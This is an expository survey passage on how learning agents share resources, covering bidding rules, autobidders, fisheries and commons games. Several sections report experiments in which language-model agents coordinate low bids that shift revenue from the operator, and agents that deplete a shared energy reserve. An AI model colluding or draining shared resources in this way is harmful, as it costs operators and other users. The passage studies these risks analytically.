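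In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents built on the same model received the same daily message about two roads and tended to avoid the same one. People-only groups stayed close to an even split. People who shared the roads with AI agents increasingly took the road the agents avoided. This helps balance the traffic, but it means people have to do the adjusting.

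### Learners that sort themselves

Agents with identical learning rules can still behave differently. In *Optimal coordination of resources*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023) simulated 101 Q-learning agents that decided each round whether to go to a bar with room for half of them. All the agents used the same algorithm and settings and knew the previous round's attendance. With moderate exploration, attendance settled at 50 or 51, the best possible result.

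The agents managed this by specialising. Fifty always went, fifty never did, and one kept switching at random. Whichever side that agent joined became the majority, so it always lost and never learned to prefer either option. Its switching let each of the others win half the time, which reinforced their habits.

The agents could diverge because each one updated only the value of the action it had taken. Early random choices gave them different experiences, which gradually led to different preferences. In the minority game, by contrast, agents score all their tables against the same public record, whatever they did. The users in the two-route model also learned the costs of both routes, so their probabilities stayed identical. A shared history therefore makes agents alike mainly when they learn the same thing from it.

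Whether agents specialise depends on their learning settings. With almost no exploration, only about 30% of runs reached the even split, and many others got stuck in repeating cycles. With somewhat too much exploration, attendance varied more than if everyone had tossed a coin. Agents that combined a high learning rate with little weight on future rewards also did worse than coin tossing.

Mixed populations can do well too. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, simulated a minority game with 301 agents. Some were Q-learners, and the rest were classical players with two fixed look-up tables each. The agents used the two options most evenly when about 73% were classical players and 27% were Q-learners. With a larger share of classical players, the swings suddenly became much bigger. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) highlight the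 existence of a best proportion in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*.

Below that threshold, some Q-learners settled permanently on one option. Others moved together, choosing whichever option had won several times in a row. This made the recent winner more crowded and kept the other players from neglecting it for long. The two populations' swings were negatively correlated, so they partly cancelled. The Q-learners that balanced the swings in this way earned less than those that kept to one option, so their owners would have reason to replace them.

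The classical players also adapt, by switching between their tables according to past results, so the experiment compares a crude learning rule with a finer one. It does not show that 27% is the right share of learners in a population that otherwise never adapts. The classical players had histories of only three rounds, so many of them shared tables and were prone to crowding. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (Galla and De Martino, 2007) gives a more general result for populations in which some agents use a learning rule that leads to efficient use of the resource and the others use a worse one. An efficient regime exists for any fixed fraction of the better learners, however small, although the fraction affects the conditions under which it appears.

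### What diversity and randomness can do

Diversity helps when it makes agents behave differently. If agents decide independently but have different probabilities qᵢ of making a request, with an average of q, the variance of demand is

Nq(1 − q) − Σ(qᵢ − q)²

The more the agents' probabilities of making a request differ, the smaller the variance in the number of requests. If half the agents always make a request and the other half never do, the variance is zero. Using models from different companies does not guarantee such differences. Mori and Johnson's large models came from three companies and still overloaded the system in most rounds.

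Diversity can also be unfair. In the minority game, agents on both sides can win, but with a single resource, agents that never request it get nothing. Mori and Johnson classed about a quarter of their agents as conservative, and the longest spell these agents went without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. For a device that needs power or bandwidth, a wait that long amounts to a failure.

An operator can also destroy diversity by copying one agent's policy to every device. In Zheng and colleagues' example, if engineers installed the frozen policy of an agent that always goes to the bar on all 101 devices, every device would go. Testing that agent among the other 100 original agents would not reveal the problem, because the group worked well together only while its members had different policies.

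Deliberate randomness can keep copies of an agent from all making the same choice, without requiring them to specialise. It matters most for identical agents with no other way to differ. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a test in which two copies of a language model had to pick different targets. With randomness in the models' outputs switched off, they never completed the task. Predicting the other agent's choice did not help, because each copy predicted what it would have done itself. Randomness led the agents to pick different targets some of the time, but made them worse at tasks where they had to pick the same one.

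A little randomness may not be enough to prevent overload. Suppose 100 agents would all make the same choice between two equally likely options, but each independently reverses its choice 15% of the time, the rate in some of Mori and Johnson's runs. The correlation between any two agents' choices falls from 1 to 0.49, but the variance of total demand is still about 50 times what it would be if the agents chose independently. Mori and Johnson recommend going further by having a language model set the probability of a request and using a separate random draw to determine whether to make it.

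That approach requires the right probability, which changes whenever capacity or the number of agents does. Agents must also keep to that probability. Under the scoring rule in these experiments, an agent gains by requesting more often than recommended, and a learning agent may discover this from its own scores. As more agents do so, overload becomes more frequent, even if they all still decide independently.

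## How agents learn to exploit sharing and auction rules

Operators can discourage excessive requests by charging users. One well-known rule divides a network link's capacity in proportion to users' bids, which is efficient if users treat the price as given. But a learning agent can discover that its bids affect the price, and several agents can learn that they all pay less if they all bid less.

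### Kelly's proportional rule

Frank Kelly proposed the rule in 1997. Each user sends the operator a payment w, its bid. If the link has capacity C, the price per unit is

p = (sum of all bids) / C

and a user who bids w receives d = w/p units. With a capacity of 10 and bids of 2 and 3, for example, the price is 0.5 and the users receive 4 and 6 units. The operator does not need to know what capacity is worth to anyone.

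Let U(d) be the value, in money, that a user gets from d units. Each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. The slope U′(d) is the user's marginal value, meaning what a little more capacity would be worth per unit. A price-taking user expects one more unit of money to buy 1/p units of capacity. It therefore raises its bid as long as its marginal value is above the price, and stops when

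U′(d) = p

Everyone faces the same price p, so all users who receive capacity have the same marginal value. Users who value even the first unit at less than p bid nothing. The operator then cannot raise the total value by moving capacity between users, because the loser would lose at least as much as the winner gained. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) give a full proof of this result, which is due to Kelly, and then ask what happens when users stop taking the price as given.

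### What a large user learns

When a user raises its bid, the price also rises, so the extra money buys less than 1/p. If the other users' bids add up to W, the user's share is d = C × w/(w + W), and one more unit of money buys

C × W/(w + W)² = (1 − d/C) / p

units of capacity. A user with half the link gets only half as much for its extra money as the price suggests. It does best where the marginal value of that capacity equals the money spent, which gives

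U′(d) × (1 − d/C) = p

For a user with 1% of the link, the new factor is 0.99 and hardly matters. A large user stops bidding while its marginal value is still well above the price, so some of the capacity goes to users who value it less.

The worst case has a link of capacity 1, one large user who values capacity at 1 per unit, and very many small users who value it at about 1/2. The efficient outcome gives the large user the whole link, for a total value of 1. Price-taking users would reach this outcome at a price of 1, which is too high for the small users.

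If users account for their effect on the price, each small user still has a factor of almost 1, so its condition gives p = 1/2. The large user's condition is then 1 × (1 − d) = 1/2, so it takes half the link. The total value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

An agent does not need to know any of these formulas to end up there. The small users' bids add up to 0.25 at this equilibrium, and if they stay there, the large user's results are:

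| Large user's bid | Its share of the link | Price | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 29% | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A price-taker would raise its bid to 0.75, where the price equals its value and it makes no profit. An agent that tried different bids and tracked its average profit from each would settle on 0.25.

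Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that no case is worse than this one. A single link with at least two users has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and its total value is at least three-quarters of the maximum. The bound also holds for networks in which users bid on each link separately, but there the original rule may have no equilibrium. For example, every user may need two links in a row, the second with more capacity than the first. If anyone pays for the second link, someone is overpaying and gains by cutting their bid. If nobody pays for it, nobody receives any of it, and any user can claim all of it with a tiny bid. To restore an equilibrium, they let users request capacity without paying on links where nobody else pays.

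The bound applies at equilibrium, and learning agents may not be in one. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) points out that the original proof also assumes users know each other's valuations. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (2014) gives bounds for users who lack this knowledge. It also covers coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of play in which no user would have done better on average by always making the same bid. Agents whose average regret falls to zero approach such patterns even if their bids never settle, so the rule still guarantees some efficiency with these agents.

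The outcome also depends on how quickly the users adjust. Suppose the small users react within seconds, while the large user tests each bid for a day. Whenever the price drops below 1/2, the small users bid until it returns to 1/2. The large user finds that a bid of w buys 2w units and leaves a profit of w, so it raises its bid to almost 0.5 and takes nearly the whole link. The total value is close to 1 again, but the operator collects only half of what price-taking users would have paid.

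### Language-model agents that cut their bids together

If all users cut their bids by the same factor, they keep the same shares and pay less. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested whether language-model agents would do this. They ran each agent in a separate session of Google's Gemini Pro, collected the bids and reported the results to the agents before the next round. The agents could therefore adapt only through the history in their sessions.

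In the main example, two agents share a link of capacity 1 and value it at 2 per unit. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the link and makes a profit of 0.5. Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round profit settled at this equilibrium.

In another prompt, Yao and colleagues told the agent that there would be ten rounds and asked it to maximise its total profit. They explained that shares stay the same if both agents lower their bids together, and advised the agent to signal with a low bid, match an opponent who bids low and punish one who exploits it. In one run, the agents were bidding 0.1 and 0.2 by the second round. The lower bidder decided to stay at 0.1, reasoning that both would make 0.9 if its opponent matched it. In the three trials plotted in the paper, profits ended close to the highest the two agents could jointly achieve.

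The agents' profits and the operator's revenue follow from the rule:

| Bids | Profit of first agent | Profit of second agent | Operator's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 and 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.45 |

As the last row shows, an agent that cares only about the current round does best against a bid of 0.1 by bidding about 0.35, so low bidding lasts only if agents expect to lose by exploiting it. Yao and colleagues tested this in a second game, in which two agents chose quantities and a higher total reduced everyone's profit per unit. The agents moved from the equilibrium quantity of 5 to the jointly best 3.75 within five rounds. When the experimenters made one agent produce 5.625, the other raised its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut back sharply. As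 the announced end approached, an agent began to raise its quantity again, and in the last round it played its selfish best response.

Keeping the number of rounds secret may not reliably prevent such endings. Without a stated horizon, the agents switched unpredictably between short-term and long-term play, and their behaviour became unstable and depended heavily on the model. Agents with a long horizon but no advice about cooperation started from partly random actions and changed them very slowly.

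These experiments show that the agents could carry out a plan to keep bids low. They are weaker evidence that agents would invent one, because the bidding prompt contained both the idea and the punishment strategy. Yao and colleagues also report few trials. Still, an owner who wants higher profits could easily write such a prompt.

### Cooperation or collusion?

Yao and colleagues describe the low-bid outcome as the social optimum, but they count only the agents' profits as welfare. Every row of the table sums to 2 once the operator's revenue is included. Since both agents value capacity equally, every division of the link creates the same total value, and the bid cuts only move money from the operator to the users.

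*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses the word collusion for unwanted cooperation in competitive settings, such as markets. By that definition, the same behaviour can be collusion in one setting and not in another. If two university departments bid for computing time with tokens that have no other use, nobody loses when they both bid less. But if a commercial operator relies on bids to pay for the link, the same behaviour costs it 80% of its revenue.

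Even an operator that doesn't need the money loses information about how much its users value capacity. Suppose it can add capacity at a cost of 0.5 per unit, and each extra unit is worth 2 to either user, so expanding is worthwhile. The operator would expand if it saw the price of 2 that price-taking users produce, or the Nash equilibrium price of 1. But at a price of 0.2, it would conclude that its users hardly need the link. It would make the same mistake if it used this price to adjust its network fees.

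A collapsed price also lets in users who have little need for the link. Suppose a third user values capacity at 0.5 per unit. It would not bid at the equilibrium price of 1, but if the other two are bidding 0.1 each, its best bid is about 0.12, which gives it 37% of the link. The total value then drops from 2 to about 1.45, less than three-quarters of the maximum. The bound does not rule this out because it applies only at equilibrium, and the two original users are not at one. They may respond by raising their bids, but the loss continues until they do.

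### Why targets break truthful bidding

Under Kelly's rule, a user's bid affects the price it pays. A classic way to prevent this is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a click on an advertisement is worth $1 to an advertiser. Bidding $1.20 instead of $1 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between the two, and then the advertiser wins a click at a loss. Bidding $0.80 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $0.80 and $1, and then the advertiser misses a profitable click. A bid of exactly $1 is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do.

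This argument applies to one auction and to a bidder that wants the largest difference between value and payment. Advertisers increasingly leave bidding to programs, called autobidders, which have a different goal. An advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $2 each. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, show that truthful bidding is no longer best for such goals. In their example, an autobidder that bids the true values wins two items worth 8 in total and pays 7. A third item is worth 7 and costs 8. If the autobidder raises all its bids by a sixth, it wins this item too, and pays 15 for a total value of 15. It loses 1 on the third item but still meets its target, because it saved 1 on the first two.

 

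Autobidders commonly set bids by multiplying all the true values by one number, the bid factor. An autobidder raises this factor while it is doing better than its target and lowers it while it is doing worse. Because only the bid factors change, while the values and the auction rule stay the same, an autobidder of this kind is a very simple online learner.

### Autobidders that never settle

Paes Leme and colleagues studied what happens when several autobidders adjust their factors against one another. Suppose two bidders compete for two items, and each values its favourite at 2 and the other item at 1. If both factors are 2, each bidder wins its favourite at a price of 2, its full value. But if the first bidder's factor rises to 2.1, the second pays 2.1 for an item worth 2, misses its target and lowers its factor. This makes the first bidder's favourite cheaper, so the first bidder raises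 its factor further. The gap grows until one factor is 2 and the other is 1. The factors do settle, but a small initial difference determines which advertiser ends up in the stronger position.

With three bidders it may not settle. Suppose bidders A, B and C each have a favourite item worth 2 to them, and each also sets the price of another bidder's favourite, which it values at 1. A sets the price for B, B for C, and C for A. While each wins only its favourite, the factors change at these rates:

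- A's factor: 2 − C's factor
- B's factor: 2 − A's factor
- C's factor: 2 − B's factor

If A raises its factor, B pays more and lowers its own. C then pays less and raises its factor. This raises A's price, so A has to reverse its increase, but by then the others are responding to its earlier bids. In these equations, the factors spiral outwards from the balance at 2, and each full turn multiplies a small deviation by about 38. Eventually the bidders start to win or lose other items, which limits the swings. In simulations with values that varied randomly around similar averages, the factors went into the same limit cycle from several random starting points.

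Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two autobidders always converge if each item is a negligible part of the total and the factors stay bounded. In simulations of larger rings, those with an odd number of bidders cycled, while those with an even number settled, with high and low factors alternating around the ring. With nine bidders in three linked rings, the factors moved in a pattern that combined two rhythms and never exactly repeated.

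An advertiser might not notice any of this. A bidder's factor changes at a rate equal to its surplus over its target, so the average surplus over a period is the total change in the factor divided by the length of the period. If the factor stays within limits, this average shrinks towards zero as the period gets longer. A monthly report would show the advertiser meeting its target even if its bids were swinging widely, just as the swings in the two-route model didn't show up in average traffic.

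In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) showed that autobidders can behave chaotically. They designed a market whose bid factors closely imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour. Their evidence for chaos in this market combines proofs with numerical calculations. The bidders adjust continuously, so the chaos does not come from taking steps that are too large, but the market is an elaborate construction.

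Even two autobidders competing for two items can behave chaotically if they adjust in separate steps and their learning rate is high. The proof that two autobidders converge assumes continuous adjustment, so it doesn't cover this case. Large steps can overshoot a balance that small ones would reach, as with the route choosers.

Both teams assumed perfect knowledge of values and an unchanging set of items, so their results show what autobidders can do but don't establish how often real markets behave this way. Instability also doesn't necessarily ruin efficiency. Anagnostides and colleagues cite proofs that, for some closely related bidding rules, a standard measure of advertisers' total value stays at least half its maximum even if the bids never converge.

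Whether bids settle also depends on the auction format. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, the factors all converge to 1, whatever the market. In one simulated market where bids cycled under second-price rules, they settled once the winner's own bid made up more than about 15% of the price. However, using one factor for every item may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction, so advertisers might switch to software that behaves differently.

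### Cycling bids in search advertising

Early search advertising shows that first-price auctions can be unstable. Overture, which sold advertisements next to search results, charged advertisers what they bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, examined advertisers' bids on Overture for 1,000 leading keywords between June 2002 and June 2003.

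They explain the pattern with two advertisers, to whom a click is worth $0.60 and $0.80. When the first bids $0.60, the second bids $0.61 and takes the top position. The first can't profitably go higher, so it drops to the minimum, say $0.05, and keeps second place for much less. The second then needs to bid only $0.06. The two advertisers outbid each other by a cent at a time until the price reaches $0.61 again, and the first drops back to the minimum.

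Some advertisers used software that followed this logic automatically, which made the cycles worse. Edelman and Ostrovsky found that bids rose gradually and then fell suddenly, in a sawtooth pattern, for most keywords and in most periods. The software followed fixed rules, so these cycles did not depend on learning.

Because of the cycles, the advertiser who valued the top position most held it only part of the time. Their effect on revenue is less clear. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a generalisation of the second-price auction that makes truthful bidding optimal when several positions are for sale. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, revenue would have been 7% to 9% higher. But across all keywords, the ratio of estimated to actual revenue averaged only 0.66, so Overture earned more from its unstable auction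 on most of them. These estimates are lower bounds, because Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value.

By 2005 Google and Yahoo, which had bought Overture, used auctions based on second prices. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. On both search engines, an advertisement typically stayed on top for only 14 minutes, although one advertiser held the top position for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. Edelman and Ostrovsky had no bid data for this period, so they could not rule out technical causes for the changes.

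### Misreporting to one's own agent

Bidders that learn from the results of past bids can undermine a second-price auction even without spending targets. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), each owner tells a learning agent what an item is worth, and the agents bid against each other in a long series of auctions. The agents use multiplicative weights, the algorithm from the two-route model.

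In one simulation, the item was worth 1 to one owner and 0.5 to the other. If both agents bid truthfully, the first owner's agent would win every auction and pay 0.5. It won almost every auction but paid only about 0.27 on average. Once the first agent had learned to bid above 0.5, the second earned nothing whatever it bid, so it had no reason to prefer 0.5 to a lower bid. The second agent's bids stayed spread between 0 and 0.5, and those bids set the price. According to Kolumbus and Nisan, earlier researchers had shown that agents learn to bid truthfully if they all first spend a long period trying bids at random.

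The low price gives owners a reason to lie to their own agents, even though the auction still rewards truthful bids in each round. Suppose an owner values the item at 0.4 and its rival values it at 0.5. If the owner reports 0.4, its agent loses and the owner earns nothing. If the owner reports 1, the agents behave as in the first simulation. The owner's agent wins and pays about 0.27, so the owner gains about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the owner who values it less.

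Kolumbus and Nisan found similar effects in the kind of second-price auction that search engines use to sell several advertising positions, though they expect smaller losses when many advertisers compete. For a first-price auction of a single item, they proved that if agents of this kind settle into a stable pattern, the owner with the higher value wins and pays about the second-highest value, so owners have no reason to misreport their values.

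First-price auctions do not always protect the seller. Kolumbus and Nisan also studied one with two positions, where the lower position received half as many clicks and the two owners valued clicks equally. The seller's share of the total value would be 33% at the Nash equilibrium, and it was 31% when the owners reported truthfully to their learning agents. When the owners chose their reports strategically, one exaggerated its value as much as possible, the other understated its value somewhat, and the seller's share fell to 11%.

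Sellers can lose even more if agents can pay one another. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that in a second-price auction, the agent that values the item most can win every time by making small payments to the others, who learn to bid zero.

### How feedback affects low bidding

What the seller tells learning bidders after each auction can affect whether they keep bids low. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two Q-learners bidding for an item worth 1 to each. They could bid in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95, which both would bid at the Nash equilibrium of a single auction. In 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, the learners came to bid competitively in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was only 0.24.

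These agents kept no record of their opponent's past bids, so they could not have learned to threaten it with punishment. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to how the agents return to equal bids after one of them tries a different bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it learns to win by as little as possible, which pulls bids back down. This doesn't happen in a second-price auction, where the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays.

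If both agents bid 0.3, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one then tries 0.4, it wins every auction and earns 0.6, while the other earns nothing and starts to explore. If both end up bidding 0.4, each earns 0.3 on average. An agent that updates only its estimate for the bid it has just made still estimates that a bid of 0.3 earns about 0.35, so it eventually tries 0.3 again, and both agents may return to that bid together.

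The results change if the seller also reveals the lowest bid that would have won. Each agent can then work out what every other bid would have earned. Against an opponent bidding 0.4, a bid of 0.3 would have earned nothing, so its estimated value drops quickly and the agents do not go back to it. With this information, first-price bids rose to competitive levels. Google began giving bidders the same information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to first prices. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents used multiplicative weights, which updates every option after each round, and this helps explain why they did not keep first-price bids low.

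Later simulations suggest that low bids arise under fewer conditions than they first appeared to. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that they depended on the agents' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set very high. Bids were also significantly higher when a Q-learner faced a different algorithm instead of a copy of itself. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), average revenue with basic Q-learners was almost the same in first-price and second-price auctions. Second-price auctions earned more with two other learning methods, and first-price auctions earned more with software that paces its spending. A seller therefore can't choose the better format without knowing what software its bidders use.

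The effect of what the seller reveals also depends on the kind of agent. More information made the Q-learners compete, but it helped Yao and colleagues' language-model agents cooperate. In groups of more than two, those agents kept their joint profits high when they could see each other's actions, and behaved erratically when they saw only the total. They could calculate their own profits from the total, but could not tell which agent had stopped cooperating. A seller that publishes every bid to discourage low bidding by Q-learners may therefore make low bidding easier for language-model agents to sustain.

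## Why limits and prices based on past behaviour fail

Operators who don't trust their users' bids can set a limit on use, or let a formula adjust the price as demand changes. They usually base both on users' past behaviour. If users later become more efficient, the limit will be too loose, and if they become more sensitive to price, the price can start to oscillate.

### A limit that wears out

Fisheries are the standard example. A regulator may limit fishing effort, measured for instance in days at sea. In the usual model, a stock of size S grows each year by

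rS(1 − S/K)

where K is the largest stock the habitat can support and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. The yearly catch is qES, where E is the effort and q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. Growth equals catch when

S = K(1 − qE/r)

A fish stock S grows fastest at half its carrying capacity K, so a regulator who wants the largest lasting catch limits fishing effort E to r/(2q), where r is the stock's intrinsic growth rate and q is the fraction of the stock caught per unit of effort. This limit keeps the stock at K/2 only if q stays at its past value. If crews learn to catch fish twice as efficiently, q doubles, qE equals r, and the stock declines towards zero even though nobody has exceeded the limit.

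Fisheries scientists call this gradual gain in efficiency technological creep, and commonly estimate it at a few per cent a year, as boats get better engines, sonar and satellite navigation. At 3% a year, a fixed limit would wear out as follows:

| Years | Efficiency, compared with the start | Steady stock, as a share of K | Steady catch, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 100% |
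| 6 | 1.2 | 40% | 96% |
| 14 | 1.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 10% | 36% |
| 23 | 2.0 | 0% | 0% |

A regulator who judges the stock by the catch per day at sea would miss most of its decline. When efficiency rises by 20%, the catch also rises by 20% at first, because the stock has not yet shrunk. Even after the stock has shrunk by a fifth, the catch is only 4% below its maximum sustainable level.

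A limit on the catch itself does not depend on q, but it lets users keep taking the same amount as the stock shrinks, whereas under an effort limit the catch falls too, which slows the decline. If the fixed catch equals the maximum growth, rK/4, any drop below half of K leaves the stock growing by less than users take, and the shortfall widens every year.

### Learning to harvest

The capacity games described earlier reset each round, whereas a stock carries forward the effects of past use. Pérolat and colleagues studied such a stock in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Their agents collected apples in a simulated world where apples grew back faster if others remained nearby. Untrained agents moved almost at random and left enough apples for regrowth. As they learned to collect efficiently, they stripped the patches and everyone's rewards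 fell. Some later learned to drive others away with a beam that temporarily removed them, and the apples partly recovered because fewer agents were harvesting.

In that experiment, the agents depleted the apples because they learned to harvest efficiently. Freezing their policies at the worst point would not have saved the apples, since the agents had already learned to strip a patch.

Language-model agents can exhaust a stock without any such training. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared renewable resource. The test did not show how far each group's use exceeded what the resource could replace, or whether self-interested agents could have done better.

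### Four agents and an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) addressed both points. Four copies of one language model each managed a small electricity user that had a private battery, a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and a demand of 10 kWh at night. On average, each user therefore needed 2.75 kWh per round from a shared reserve, or 11 kWh for the group. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and grew by the same formula as the fish stock. It started at 30 kWh, where growth is fastest.

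Each agent's instructions were to maintain its own electricity service throughout the run. They included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve it. Agents could not communicate. They could switch off some of their demand or contribute surplus to the reserve. If the reserve ran short, they had to take power from the grid.

The experimenters changed only the growth rate. The table gives the average shortfall of the reserve below its fastest-growing level over 24 rounds, with ten runs for each model and condition:

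| Maximum growth per round, against demand of 11 kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

In 29 of 30 runs of the last condition, the reserve was effectively empty at the end of at least one round. Yet the initial imbalance was small enough that each agent could have corrected it by requesting about 0.46 kWh less per round, under 5% of its nighttime demand. If all four agents had kept requesting 2.75 kWh and contributed nothing, the reserve would have run out in about ten rounds, even without wear. In the experiment, it first ran out after 14 to 20 rounds on average, depending on the model.

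Agents in this condition also needed at least 93% of their grid power in the second half of the run. A tester who stopped after 12 rounds would have seen good service and a shrinking reserve.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these results with two calculations, one in which a planner chose a common policy to maximise the value of service to the whole group, and one in which each user maximised only its own. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, which gives a loss ten rounds ahead 60% of the weight of a loss today, the reserve stayed at or above the level at which it grows fastest in both calculations. With a discount factor of 0.90, which reduces that weight to 35%, the self-interested users depleted the reserve, with shortfalls of 36% and 58% in the two scarce conditions.

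Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the depletion, because patient self-interested users could have kept the reserve going. Learning does not explain it either, because the models' weights were frozen and their prompts described the current state without a history of past withdrawals. The agents behaved like impatient users, but the experiment cannot show whether they planned badly, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help the other two models. The calculations are approximate because they restrict users to constant policies and assume an endless run.

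### Hundreds of agents and the size of the group

Incentives matter more in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which each of n agents takes either 1/(2n) or 1/n of a stock in each of 20 rounds. If everyone takes the smaller share, half the stock remains and it grows back to its full size, but if everyone takes the larger share, the stock is permanently gone after one round.

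Suppose one agent always takes the larger share while the rest hold back. The rules give these results over 20 rounds, compared with everyone holding back:

| Group size | Gain to the agent that takes more | Loss to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 42% |
| 64 | 97% | 1.5% |

In a group of four, the greedy agent bears much of the damage itself and, if the game went on long enough, would earn less per round than if it had held back. In a group of 64, it nearly doubles its income, and each victim's loss is too small to notice. These incentives exist whether or not the agents learn.

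Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies and then code them. Some prompts asked for strategies that favoured the group, others for selfish ones. The code could react to events within a game but did not change between games. Groups using only Claude's or only GPT's group-favouring strategies did well at every size tested, up to 256 agents. Groups of 64 using only Gemini's reached just 50% or so of the possible range of total rewards, so a prompt to favour the group can still produce a strategy that works only in small groups.

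The experimenters then added a form of learning. They simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude, either group-minded or selfish. After each set of games, each user compared its earnings with another user's and was more likely to copy that user's choices if the other had earned more. After 2,000 such steps, games with groups of four reached 91% of the possible range of total rewards, and 56% of users were group-minded. With groups of 64, the figures were 15% and 19%.

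Users only changed which strategies they chose, and imitation spread the ones that the incentives favoured. No individual strategy improved. The results depended on how strongly users responded to differences in earnings, but large groups still carried a greater risk of poor outcomes when the experimenters varied the strength of that response. The simulation leaves out users who stay with a product out of habit or because switching is costly.

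The remedy differs between these experiments. If a stock shrinks even when the agents' learning is frozen, as in the energy reserve, stopping further learning will not help, and the operator has to change the agents' instructions, policies or incentives. If it shrinks only as users imitate one another, tests with today's mix of users will show better results than the scheme eventually produces.

### Retuning a rule changes the data

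Updating an outdated limit can itself change the behaviour that the limit is based on. If the fishing regulator measured q every five years and reset the effort limit, efficiency growth of 3% a year would bring the steady stock no lower than about 42% of K between reviews, assuming that the limit did not affect that growth. But if a tighter limit makes crews invest more in efficiency, each update speeds up the change it is meant to correct.

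The economist Robert Lucas made a general version of this objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists were using statistical relationships from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that those relationships reflect choices people made in response to the old policy. When the policy changes, people revise their expectations and choices, and the relationships change too. More data from the old policy can measure the old behaviour more precisely but don't solve this problem.

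An operator might reply that it can simply refit the rule whenever behaviour changes. Whether this works depends on how strongly users react to each new version. Suppose users really need 100 units of computing time a month, but pad their requests by a fraction e of their latest allocation. The operator grants what they request, so

next month's allocation = m + e × this month's allocation

with m = 100. Starting from an allocation of 100, the first updates are:

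| e | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 175 | 188 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 271 | 344 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 210 | 331 | 464 | Nowhere |

Here e is the multiplier, so the allocation settles only if the absolute value of e is below 1. The multiplier can be negative, for example if users save unused time after a month with a large allocation and request less the next month.

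Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a general condition in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies predictions that influence what they predict. An operator fits a model to data, uses it, collects the data that result and fits the model again. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. Let β measure how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the fitting error, and let γ measure how sharply that error curves around its minimum. Each refit then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Repeated refitting converges if

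εβ/γ < 1

and can fail to converge otherwise. In the allocation example with squared errors, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of e, which gives the same condition as before.

Allocations can converge to a bad result. With e = 0.5, the operator ends up allocating 200 units, half of which is padding. Users request exactly 200, so the operator's forecasts are perfect and checking forecast errors would not reveal the padding.

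Learning users can change e itself. If they discover that padding benefits them and raise e from 0.5 to 0.75, the settled allocation doubles to 400. An operator who measured e once and found refitting safe would therefore have to keep measuring it. The theorem assumes that the data depend on the current model in a fixed way, so it covers users whose reactions are still changing only if those reactions settle quickly compared with the time between refits.

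### A fee that follows demand

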